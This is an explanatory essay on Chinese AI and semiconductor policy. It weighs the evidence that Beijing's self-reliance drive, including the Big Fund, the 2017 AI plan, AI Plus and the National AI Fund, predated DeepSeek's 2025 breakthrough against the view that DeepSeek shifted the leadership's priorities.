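# The case that China's push for AI self-reliance predated DeepSeek

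## What the dispute is about

For more than a decade, China's government has worked to make key technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut the country off from them. This aim is called self-reliance, and Chinese official texts also use the phrase "independent and controllable". It first focused on computer chips and basic software, and later included artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model close to the best American ones, and analysts have since disagreed about how that success affected Chinese policy. Some argue that it changed the leadership's priorities, or at least its confidence. Others argue that the goals, the programmes and much of the money were already in place.

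### What DeepSeek released

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in July 2023. The company had no outside investors, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It became famous over about two months, through three releases.

On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview online. This was an early version of a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2024) rated it level with o1-preview, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, on two mathematics tests. The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, reported scores of 52.5% for DeepSeek and 44.6% for OpenAI on one set of advanced problems, though a newer OpenAI model soon retook the lead. At this stage DeepSeek had only promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and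 allow anyone who has them to run it.

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024, this time with open weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rated it on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1, the full reasoning model, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) described it as equal to OpenAI's o1 and licensed it for anyone to use, alter and sell. On 27 January, the American chip designer Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records as the largest one-day loss in stock market history.

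Cost explains much of the alarm abroad. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a weakened version of Nvidia's leading product designed to comply with US export rules. The technical report estimates the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many investors had thought a model of this class needed at least $100 million and the best American hardware. However, the estimate covers only V3's final training run, not earlier research or failed experiments. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* and many others mistakenly give it as the cost of R1.

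The success also seems to have surprised people in China. In December 2024 The Diplomat wrote that China saw itself as far behind, and cited a visitor who had heard from many Chinese researchers that Beijing had yet to "wake up" to AI. After R1's release, Wu Qing, the chairman of China's securities regulator, said the AI field had been "deeply shocked", according to The Standard's *DeepSeek success shows China*. Liang was barely known to the public until 20 January 2025, the day R1 was released, when he was one of nine speakers at a closed-door symposium with Premier Li Qiang, according to Business Recorder.

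That invitation also supports the opposing view. Li's office must have chosen its speakers before anyone could see R1's effect on the markets, so some officials already thought highly of the company. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* goes further and argues that outsiders could have predicted DeepSeek's rise. It notes, among other signs, that the company's Beijing arm was one of thirty main drafters of a national data security standards plan in 2023. That role shows that officials knew the firm, but it is weak evidence that they expected it to catch up with OpenAI.

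### The two arguments

According to the continuity argument, DeepSeek's success changed little in Beijing's AI policy because the push for self-reliance was already under way. On this view, the measures of 2025 and 2026 carry out older plans or respond to US restrictions, and would have taken much the same form without DeepSeek. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project, that the success "has not led to a strategic adjustment".

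The shift argument holds that DeepSeek significantly changed Beijing's priorities, confidence or methods. On this view, leaders who had thought China was still catching up found that it had a company among the makers of the most capable models, and acted accordingly. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes of leaders "seemingly surprised" by their own developers and of their "newly found confidence". Nover wrote in *How DeepSeek changed China's AI ambitions* in March 2025 that the breakthrough had "reshaped Beijing's tech strategy".

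The dispute is about whether the Chinese government changed course after DeepSeek, not about who is winning the AI competition. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, for example, denies that DeepSeek was a turning point in the contest between the two countries, which is a separate question from whether Chinese policy changed.

### Why Beijing wanted self-reliance before AI was central

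In May 2015, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an industrial plan called Made in China 2025. The plan covered ten sectors, from chips and telecoms to aircraft and medical devices, and set a target for China to supply 70% of its own core components and basic materials by 2025. At that point, the government worried less about AI than about the general problem that Chinese factories assembled advanced goods around parts that only foreigners could make.

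China's leader, Xi Jinping, expressed this worry in a speech in April 2016, in which he spoke repeatedly of "core technologies". In April 2018 he called them "important instruments of the state", a phrase that in Chinese suggests both a tool and a weapon. New America's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018) notes that no official list of these technologies existed. Its own partial list includes cryptography, advanced chips, operating systems and, "lately", the hardware and algorithms behind advanced AI.

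By then US trade investigators had singled out Made in China 2025 and the state chip fund for criticism, and in April 2018 Washington announced that it would deny American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Xi visited a state-backed memory chip maker in Wuhan and reminded his hosts that China had built its atomic bomb and its first satellite under foreign blockade. He said it was time to "cast aside illusions and rely on ourselves".

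Xi (2021) set out the reasoning in full in *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*, a speech he gave on 28 May 2018 that the Communist Party's theory journal printed three years later. He said that China still had bottlenecks in high-end chips, basic software and basic algorithms, and that its "key and core technologies are controlled by others". He argued that a country may be unable to buy such technologies when it needs them, so it is secure only once it has them itself. US pressure clearly strengthened this message but did not create it, since the 2016 speech and Made in China 2025 both came before the measures against ZTE.

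The next US restrictions affected AI hardware directly. Huawei, China's largest telecoms company, designed an AI chip for servers in 2018 but relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make it. In 2019 the US Department of Commerce put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not sell without a licence. Washington then extended the ban to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and Huawei lost access to TSMC. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, dates Huawei's dependence on less advanced Chinese production to this loss.

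In October 2022 the United States, which had previously targeted single companies, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines that make advanced chips. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the two events "dual shocks" for Chinese developers, and recalls Chinese commentators asking why the breakthrough had not happened in China, five years after the government's 2017 AI plan. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the controls did modest harm at first, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. But nobody could have known that in late 2022, when the threat looked existential.

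MERICS's account suggests that China's self-reliance goals have changed since 2015. It regards the emphasis on sovereignty in AI specifically as "a relatively recent turn" and notes that earlier official documents still called for international cooperation. The goal of self-reliance in chips and core software is therefore older than the firm commitment to self-reliance across all of AI, from chips to models. MERICS attributes that later commitment to American policy. Xi was still pressing for self-sufficiency in his *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference* on 24 June 2024 (Xi, 2024), five months before R1-Lite.

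### How much weight a document carries

Both sides quote Chinese official texts, and these texts differ a good deal in what they commit anyone to do.

A State Council plan is good evidence of a government goal but weaker evidence that anything happened as a result. The Council, China's highest administrative body, usually issues such plans as notices or opinions, which do not have the force of law, according to Climate Change Laws of the World, a legal database. Officials still treat them as binding, according to lecture slides from the University of Würzburg. The central government tends to write in broad terms. *China's Industrial Policymaking Process* (Ahrens 2013) describes how ministries and local governments interpret the text as they write their own rules, which gives them much of the real influence. Matt Sheehan, writing for MacroPolo in 2018, called the 2017 AI plan a "wish list"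 that was very specific about the applications the government hoped to see and relied on private firms and local officials to produce them.

The premier presents the Government Work Report to the national legislature each March. It reviews the past year and sets targets and tasks for the next, and the legislature votes to approve it, as Xinhua's *China releases full text of government work report* (2026) shows for the most recent one. Space in the report is scarce, so ministries can take a mention as a sign that a subject has become a higher priority, though they may learn little else from it. The AI Plus initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, first appeared in the March 2024 report, but Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* points out that officials did not fully explain what it contained until they issued a directive in 2025.

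At a Politburo study session, an expert lectures China's top leaders for most of two hours. Xi then gives his view, which state media publish in a summary called the readout. According to ChinaTalk, party staff pick the expert and shape the lecture with him, sometimes through three rehearsals, and one professor needed more than three months to prepare. The usual purpose is to "solidify and broadcast" what the leader already thinks, though new policy sometimes follows. For example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its 2021 guidance on blockchain. Because the sessions are meant to repeat settled views, a readout that repeats old phrases is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A session's topic and timing may reveal more than the readout's wording.

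A state investment fund is harder to dismiss as rhetoric because it commits capital. It also takes months to arrange, so its approval date helps show when the decision was made. But the announced sum is meant to be invested over many years, and managers do not always follow their brief. MERICS found that the second phase of the state chip fund, the Big Fund, was supposed to repair weak points in the supply chain, yet much of its money went into chip factories, as in the first phase. The heaviest state support has also gone to chips, while developers of AI models have received far less direct help, so a large chip fund is poor evidence of how much Beijing cared about companies like DeepSeek.

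### Goal, rank, means and cause

People who disagree about whether "policy" changed are often talking about different parts of it. One part is the goal, or what Beijing ultimately wants, such as chips that no foreign government can withhold. Another is the priority of that goal relative to others, such as economic growth, financial caution or control over what people read online. A goal can stay the same for ten years while its priority rises or falls, and the attention it gets from top leaders is usually the best sign of its priority.

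Beijing can pursue the goal by roughly three means. It can spend money, through funds, subsidies or cheap computing power. It can persuade, using speeches and slogans to show companies and local officials what will please the centre. Or it can compel, by forbidding a purchase or ordering a switch to Chinese products. Subsidies are paid from the state budget, while a ban burdens the company that wanted the foreign chip, so a move from subsidies to bans is a real change even if the goal is decades old.

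Cause is the hardest of the four to establish. If rank or means did change after January 2025, DeepSeek is one possible reason, but so are tighter US controls, a weak economy, and deadlines that older plans had set for 2025. The order of events is not enough to tell which was responsible. Caixin Global (2026), in a review of the year, describes DeepSeek's breakthrough and then writes that "government support followed", giving as its first example the AI targets that the State Council set in August 2025. Those targets belong to AI Plus, which the premier had announced ten months before DeepSeek-R1 was released. DeepSeek may have made the targets bolder or brought them forward, but it cannot have given Beijing the idea for AI Plus.

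A case from January 2026 shows how both sides can be partly right. The Chinese state had been paying to build up a domestic chip industry since 2014. That January, customs officials were instructed to tell Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, according to a Reuters report relayed by the German broadcaster DW. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others had already ordered more than two million of them, at an estimated value of over $50 billion, and it was unclear whether the instruction amounted to a formal ban. Xi had described the same goal of making chips in China in 2018, which supports the argument for continuity. But the state had moved from subsidy towards compulsion, to the serious detriment of China's own AI companies, which supports the argument for a shift. Neither side has yet shown that DeepSeek had anything to do with it.

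## Plans and money before DeepSeek-R1, 2014 to January 2025

Beijing was paying for self-reliance in chips before it had a comprehensive plan for AI. In 2014 the central government set up the Big Fund, a state investment fund that buys shares in Chinese chip companies. It raised 138.7 billion yuan, mostly from the finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank, according to Wang's ChinaTalk essay *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The fund invested in 23 companies, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), including SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and YMTC, its largest maker of memory chips. The aim was to expand the whole chip industry, and AI was not yet the reason.

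### The 2017 AI plan

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, including target sizes for the AI industry and related industries. The targets below come from the full translation in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017).

| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
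|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | China is the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

In the same document, the State Council conceded that "there is still a gap" between China and the developed countries. It listed what China lacked, including major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and "high-end chips". The State Council had therefore put both the ambition to lead and the worry about chips in writing seven and a half years before DeepSeek-R1.

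But the drafters made "Open-Source and Open" one of their basic principles, and they wanted China to take an active part in global research. Elsa Kania, a contributor to Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, noted that the government was also encouraging Chinese AI companies to buy foreign firms and open research centres abroad. So in 2017 Beijing still expected to draw on foreign technology and talent while it repaired its weaknesses. The plan supports the continuity argument on the goal of leadership and the concern about chips, but it is weaker evidence for the later aim of a wholly domestic supply chain.

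Rogier Creemers, writing in the same collection, called the plan "not a moonshot" and complained that it gave little idea of how to reach its goals "other than by throwing money at the problem". He still thought it a mistake to dismiss the plan, because officials had spent real political capital on it and he expected considerable resources to follow. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan as a science ministry's attempt to stay relevant, and they expected private companies to do more for Chinese AI than government planners. DeepSeek, the offshoot of a hedge fund, fits that forecast well, so its success is poor evidence that the plan worked. The continuity argument does not depend on the plan's success, because it concerns what Beijing wanted.

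### Chip targets and "our own hands"

Five months later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set technical targets for part of the plan. Its three-year action plan of 12 December 2017, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018), included targets for "neural network chips", which are processors built for machine learning. By 2020 the ministry wanted a data-centre chip that could perform 128 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, with an efficiency of more than one trillion operations a second per watt. It wanted chips for devices to reach the same efficiency and to be in large-scale commercial use in products such as phones and self-driving cars.

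Anyone could check in 2020 whether a Chinese company had met these targets, so they are firmer evidence of intent than the State Council's broad goals. But chips were one item on the ministry's long list, which also included 96% accuracy in Chinese speech recognition and a market share of more than 90% for smart televisions. The chip targets also covered performance and commercial use but not the place of manufacture, so a processor that a Chinese company designed and TSMC made in Taiwan, like Huawei's AI chip of 2018, could have met them.

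On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held a study session on AI. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising on the 2017 plan, gave the lecture. According to the readout, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi told officials to ensure that "critical and core AI technologies are firmly grasped in our own hands".

This is the strongest early text for the continuity argument. Xi had complained in May 2018 that others controlled China's core technologies, and five months later he made the same point specifically about AI. His words are also some evidence against MERICS's judgement that the emphasis on sovereignty in AI is fairly recent, although most of the readout concerns the use of AI in industry and public services. The session took place six months after Washington moved to cut off ZTE, so it cannot show that Xi would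 have made the demand without American pressure. But the demand predates DeepSeek, and its core was already more than six years old when he called for an "independent and controllable" AI system at another session in April 2025.

### The state becomes the main investor

In 2019 the government raised a second phase of the Big Fund, worth 204.2 billion yuan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this phase the main source of state investment in Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. According to TrendForce, the largest single investment, $1.5 billion, still went to a chip manufacturer, SMIC.

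National and local governments also run venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies. These funds invested $912 billion over a decade, 23% of it in AI-related firms, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief by Stanford University's SCCEI on a 2024 paper by Martin Beraja and colleagues. That 23% is about $210 billion, far more than the Big Fund has ever raised. But the "AI-related" label covers 1.4 million firms, few of which can have been trying to build models like DeepSeek's.

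The state's role grew partly because other investors left. Wang reports that the share of Chinese venture capital deals involving foreign investors, measured by value, fell from 54.8% in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. Beijing's crackdown on large technology companies, which began in 2021, also hurt private funding at home. By 2024 state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money in venture funds. This shift in funding happened before R1, but much of it looks like the state filling a gap it had helped create rather than carrying out a long-term plan.

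### AI Plus in March 2024

MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* finds that the share of Chinese party and state documents that mention AI has risen consistently since 2015 and reached 9% in 2024. The trend is strong evidence that official interest in AI predated R1. But the measure is crude, because a rule on chatbot censorship counts as much as a chip subsidy, and a mention of AI need not have anything to do with self-reliance. Because the count ends in 2024, it also cannot show whether official interest grew faster after R1.

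The premier announced AI Plus in the Government Work Report of 5 March 2024. Xinhua's *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024) reported it that morning, so some later papers are wrong to date the initiative to December 2024. In the official English text, Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government (II)* (2024), "launch an AI Plus initiative" is one clause of a sentence in which the government also promises more research on big data and AI, and internationally competitive "digital industry clusters". The passage is about the digital economy and also includes plans for digital factories, smart cities and a national computing system.

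The government's promise to "move faster to boost self-reliance and strength in science and technology" appears in a separate passage on science, which does not mention AI. The premier therefore presented AI Plus as a way to modernise the economy and did not suggest that it would replace foreign technology. The AI Plus clause shows that Beijing already wanted to spread AI through the economy, but it is not evidence of an early drive for self-reliance in AI.

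Better evidence on self-reliance in AI itself comes from *China’s AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (2024), a policy brief published in April by IGCC, a University of California institute, and MERICS. It argues that the Communist Party had long favoured home-grown innovation, but that American policies had turned greater self-reliance in AI from a preference into a necessity. The brief appeared nine months before R1, so hindsight about DeepSeek cannot have influenced it. Its claim that American policy was the cause differs from the claim that Beijing was simply following its own old plans.

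### The third Big Fund

The third phase of the Big Fund registered as a company on 24 May 2024 with capital of 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion. That was about 1 billion yuan more than the first two phases combined, which had raised 138.7 billion and 204.2 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund III’ Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024). Ni, in *注册资本3440亿元!国家大基金三期来了,目标对准“卡脖子”环节*, a Chinese-language report for the Global Times, gives the first phase a registered capital of 98.7 billion yuan, less than it eventually raised. By registered capital, the third phase exceeds the first two combined by about 41 billion yuan.

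All the money comes from the state or from companies it controls. TechNode, a website on Chinese technology, lists the finance ministry as the largest of 19 shareholders, with 17.4%. An arm of the China Development Bank holds 10.5%, and Shanghai Guosheng Group, a state-owned company, holds 8.7%. Six large state banks together promised 114 billion yuan, about a third of the total, as Liu and Ma reported in *Six banks to invest in big way in IC fund* (2024). Each of the four biggest banks promised 21.5 billion yuan, to be paid within ten years.

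The government raised this sum even though the fund's record was mixed. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery in March 2024, two months before the new phase began, according to Lim (2024), in *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*. But in 2023 SMIC had made an advanced chip for a Huawei phone, which surprised American officials who thought export controls had put such a chip out of China's reach. Linghao Bao, an analyst at Trivium China, told Lim that the size of the fund suggested Beijing was "now more confident" of progress in semiconductors. Bao saw this new confidence, at least in chips, eight months before R1, whereas supporters of the shift argument often credit DeepSeek with making China's leaders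 more confident.

Advanced AI needs chips, but so do phones, cars and weapons, so the 344 billion yuan should not be treated as a programme for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Chinese analysts cited by CSET expected the fund to prioritise chipmaking equipment. Analysts at China Fortune Securities, a Chinese broker, were the most inclined to link the fund to AI. In a note that Liu and Ma quote, they predicted investment in high-value memory chips as AI chips and memory became more important to the industry.

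The fund was also slow to collect and spend its capital. A year after its launch it had gathered only part of the planned sum, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *China to pivot $50 billion chip fund to fighting U.S. squeeze*. Officials had become more selective after earlier investments produced few breakthroughs, though they expected the shortfall to be temporary. At the end of June 2025, KrASIA's *China targets lithography, EDA in new chip fund* still described the first deals as some months away. The deals TrendForce described by August 2026 were modest. One of the main ones, in a maker of chip-stacking equipment, was worth 450 million yuan, little more than a thousandth of the fund. By then the fund's managers had also bought into several AI chip designers. The third phase is good evidence of what Beijing intended in May 2024, but very little of the money can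 have reached anyone before DeepSeek became famous.

### The National AI Fund

The third phase soon financed a separate fund for AI. The authorities approved the National AI Fund on 17 January 2025 with capital of 60.06 billion yuan, Qi reported in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. According to *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift* (zhangxinyue, 2025), the third Big Fund supplied 60 billion yuan of this and was the only limited partner, an investor that provides money but does not run the fund. That contribution equals about 17% of the third phase's registered capital. Adding the two funds' capital together would count this money twice.

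Officials approved the fund on 17 January 2025, three days before DeepSeek released R1, so the release did not prompt it. Chinese media reported the fund on the day of the release (Global Times, *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations*, 2025). DeepSeek-V3 is harder to rule out as a cause because it came out on 26 December, 22 days before the approval. Still, that is very little time to design a fund and commit 60 billion yuan from a company with 19 shareholders. V3 might have sped up the last steps, but it is unlikely to have been the reason for the fund.

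Wang and the business technology website Verdict both link the fund to US chip controls that Washington had tightened shortly before. The new controls came only a few days before the fund, too late to have caused it if V3, three weeks before, was also too late. The wider controls of October 2022 are a more plausible cause, since officials had more than two years to respond to them. The timing is also consistent with the government deciding on the fund when it set up the third phase in May 2024, or soon after.

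The January registration also reveals little about the fund's purpose, listing only general business such as equity investment and asset management. Zhang Jianhua, an official at the industry ministry, gave more detail at a meeting in Shenzhen in April 2025, when R1 was already well known in Chinese technology. He said the fund would run for 13 years and "invest early, invest small" in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. It would also follow progress in robots and other machines controlled by AI, he said. DeepSeek could have influenced these choices even though it did not prompt the fund. By 2026 the fund was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek itself, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*.

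zhangxinyue describes the fund as a shift from supporting chips to supporting the whole AI industry. That seems right, and it is awkward for both sides. Beijing did change how it used its money, as the shift argument would lead one to expect, but it had committed the 60 billion yuan before R1 existed as a public product.

### A steady plan or a habit of reacting

So far, "continuity" could mean that Chinese officials were following a long-term plan whose main lines they had settled by 2017, or that they habitually spend more whenever foreigners move ahead or cut off supplies. Either would have put plans and money in place before DeepSeek, but the two lead to different expectations about what came afterwards.

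Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, favours the idea of a long-term plan. He finds a "clear throughline" from the 2017 plan to the AI Plus policy of August 2025 in official interest in artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work). Wang puts more emphasis on reaction to events. She places the Big Fund's 2019 phase after "China’s AlphaGo moment" and its 2024 phase after the launch of ChatGPT. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017.

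The link between AlphaGo and the fund's 2019 phase is weak. The money arrived two years after Ke Jie's defeat, and much of it went to chip factories and equipment makers, an unlikely response to a Go program. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* instead places the 2019 phase in the context of rising technological tension with the United States, which put Huawei on its Entity List that year. AlphaGo is a more natural explanation for the 2017 AI plan, which the State Council completed six weeks after the match with Ke Jie. But officials must have begun drafting such a long document before that match, though perhaps not before AlphaGo's match with Lee.

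ChatGPT is a more plausible trigger for the 2024 phase, since Wang says that phase was meant to increase production of AI chips and the equipment to make them. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the export controls of October 2022, so a fund launched in May 2024 followed both by about a year and a half. Reporting at the time stressed the controls. The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024), for example, said they had given China's commitment to self-sufficiency "renewed urgency". Chinese experts told Ni that the country would have needed such a fund even without American pressure. Ni's article appeared in Global Times, a party-owned newspaper with an obvious interest in that answer, but the dates give it some support. The government launched the three phases five years apart, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, and the first came before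 AlphaGo, ChatGPT and the main US controls.

The five-year rhythm of the chip funds suggests that Beijing would have raised a third in about 2024 anyway, while the US controls, and perhaps ChatGPT, probably help to explain its size and its emphasis on equipment and AI chips. If so, Beijing had a lasting goal but adjusted its spending to events abroad. Its past responses would then be a poor guide to how it would respond to DeepSeek, because AlphaGo, the ZTE ban and ChatGPT had all shown China's leaders that the country was behind or exposed, while DeepSeek was the first of these shocks to suggest that a Chinese company had nearly caught up.

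## How Beijing responded, January to July 2025

Liang Wenfeng's meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025 was less unusual than it later seemed. The premier was collecting comments on the draft Government Work Report, and Robin Li, head of the search company and AI developer Baidu, had attended a similar meeting a year earlier, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism*. The premier's office therefore wanted the AI industry's views before R1 existed.

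Liang met Xi four weeks later, on 17 February, at a symposium Xi held in Beijing for private entrepreneurs. Six of them spoke: the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the agricultural group New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. Liang sat in the front row but did not speak, according to Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*. In the official account, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), Xi talked about fair competition, affordable finance and the legal rights of private firms. The account mentions neither AI policy nor DeepSeek.

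Liang's attendance shows his new standing, but it is poor evidence of a change in AI policy. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, took it as proof that the government had made AI a core part of its national strategy. Technology entrepreneurs did make up a larger share of the guests than at a similar meeting in 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). But the weak economy was reason enough to hold the meeting. Xi had met entrepreneurs in 2018 and 2020, both times when business confidence was low, and legislators had begun work in late 2024 on a law to promote the private sector.

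### The March 2025 Government Work Report

The premier described AI Plus in more detail in 2025 than in 2024, when he gave it a single clause. In the *Report on the Work of the Government* (Li, 2025), delivered on 5 March, he promised to support "the extensive application of large-scale AI models" and to develop smart electric cars, AI-enabled phones and computers, and intelligent robots. He also promised more funding for future industries, including embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. Thome (2025), in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, found that no earlier Government Work Report had mentioned large models or embodied AI, although every one since 2018 had mentioned AI.

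The new passage was longer and more concrete, but Li kept it under the heading of the digital economy. His passage on scientific self-reliance again did not mention AI. He promised there to mobilise national resources for breakthroughs in "core technologies in key fields", a phrase he had also used in 2024. Six weeks after R1, Li was therefore still presenting AI Plus mainly as a way to modernise the economy.

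DeepSeek may explain some of the new wording, since officials were still revising the draft when R1 came out. Chen Changsheng, deputy head of the drafting group, said global markets were reassessing Chinese assets, partly because of AI, according to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*. He probably had DeepSeek at least partly in mind. But officials already knew about large models. Regulators had registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and by late January 2025 the industry ministry had a committee to write standards for them.

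An earlier policy also weakens the case that DeepSeek changed state spending. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Nover that DeepSeek had persuaded policymakers to "push hard on tech advancement now", and pointed to a larger programme of central bank lending for technology, a new national venture capital fund, and plans to let unprofitable firms list their shares. But in early January, before R1, the State Council had issued guidelines telling government funds to take more risks and to "invest early, invest small, invest long-term", ChinaTalk reported. An industry ministry official was repeating this policy, not a lesson from DeepSeek, when he said in April that the National AI Fund would "invest early, invest small".

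### The rush to adopt DeepSeek

Local officials reacted faster than the central government. In February, Zhengzhou's Communist Party chief, An Wei, told senior officials to "deeply study and master" models such as DeepSeek and use them in making decisions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). The city of Foshan added DeepSeek to its online government services. The Star described these as the first instructions to officials to use a specific model in their decisions.

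Seventy-two provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek by early March, according to a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding that Thome cites. Guiyang used it in a public chatbot, a telephone line for residents and a system for dispatching emergency services. Beijing's city government promoted an "AI civil servant", a tool that advises businesses around the clock. Six state energy and chemical groups, including Sinopec and PetroChina, had installed DeepSeek's models in their own systems by 26 February, according to *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* (Li Jiaying, 2025).

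DeepSeek's clearest effect on the Chinese state in these months was that state institutions rapidly adopted it. According to Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025), state bodies had found the best earlier models risky or expensive because they were either foreign-controlled or closed. DeepSeek was Chinese and had published its weights, which removed both obstacles.

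The political motive for adopting AI predated DeepSeek. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call AI Plus a "policy meme", a slogan the leadership uses to tell officials what it wants without assigning tasks to particular ministries. They compare the rush to the months after the 2017 AI plan, when local governments and state firms also hurried to buy AI products and impress their superiors. By late March, the central government had not announced whether it would use DeepSeek itself. Chen warned against too many "private deployments", separate installations like those the energy companies had just completed. DeepSeek thus greatly sped up the spread of AI through the state, which the premier had made a goal in 2024.

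The rush also increased demand for chips. Singer and Sheehan warned that a shortage of advanced hardware could hold back the use of DeepSeek's models across the country. DeepSeek's success therefore gave Beijing another reason to want Chinese chips, even if it didn't change the written policy.

### The Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. The comparison below uses CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) and DigiChina's translation of the 2018 readout.

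| Theme | October 2018 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core technology | Keep core AI technologies "in our own hands" | "Concentrate our efforts on mastering core technologies" | Repeated |
| Chips and software | Not named | High-end chips and basic software, in an "autonomously controllable" system | More specific |
| Applications | Let demand and the market guide development | "Strongly oriented toward applications" | Repeated, but now in the headline |
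| Risk | Analyse and prevent "potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks", with monitoring, early warning and emergency response | More specific, in stronger language |
| International cooperation | None | Help for developing countries and common global rules | New to the sessions |

The passage on chips matters most for self-reliance. Bill Bishop, who writes the Sinocism newsletter, called it bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei. But Xi had already named high-end chips and basic software as weaknesses in May 2018. In 2025 he added the instruction to build the hardware and software together, as one system for AI.

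Xi gave fewer examples of applications than in 2018, when he listed health care, elder care, policing and smart cities. But he was more specific about how the state should help, naming government procurement, taxes, intellectual property rules and AI teaching at every stage of education. ChinaTalk took the greater prominence of applications to mean that Xi cared more about spreading existing technology than inventing new technology.

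Both the risk measures and the international passage had precedents in Chinese policy. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the research group Concordia AI noted in the DigiChina forum that officials had included similar risk measures in ethics guidelines in 2021 and in an emergency response plan revised in February 2025. China had published its own proposals for global AI governance in October 2023. Bishop thought the passage on developing countries read like an answer to a draft American rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power. If he was right, Xi was responding to Washington in that passage rather than to DeepSeek.

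Three months after R1's release, Xi praised a "systematic leap" in China's AI capabilities but said that "shortcomings remain" in basic theory and key core technologies, according to the Chinese text and translation in Sinocism. CSET's translation omits the sentence about shortcomings, which makes Xi sound slightly more satisfied than he was.

### How specialists read the April session

Kristy Loke argued that there had been no "strategic adjustment", citing Xi's commitment to what Chinese officials call the new whole-of-nation approach, in which the state supplies organisation and resources and companies are expected to produce the breakthroughs. She also traced the emphasis on applications to guidance that Xi gave in 2020. Helen Toner of CSET was likewise struck by how closely the readout matched earlier messages. She noted that it did not mention language models, reasoning models or AI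 agents, and that Zheng did not work in the areas then booming.

Toner's observation is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek transformed the leadership's thinking, since R1 was both a language model and a reasoning model. But she acknowledged that leaders might prefer not to discuss newer technology in front of an outside audience. Familiar wording is also normal for a study session, whatever the leaders had privately concluded about DeepSeek.

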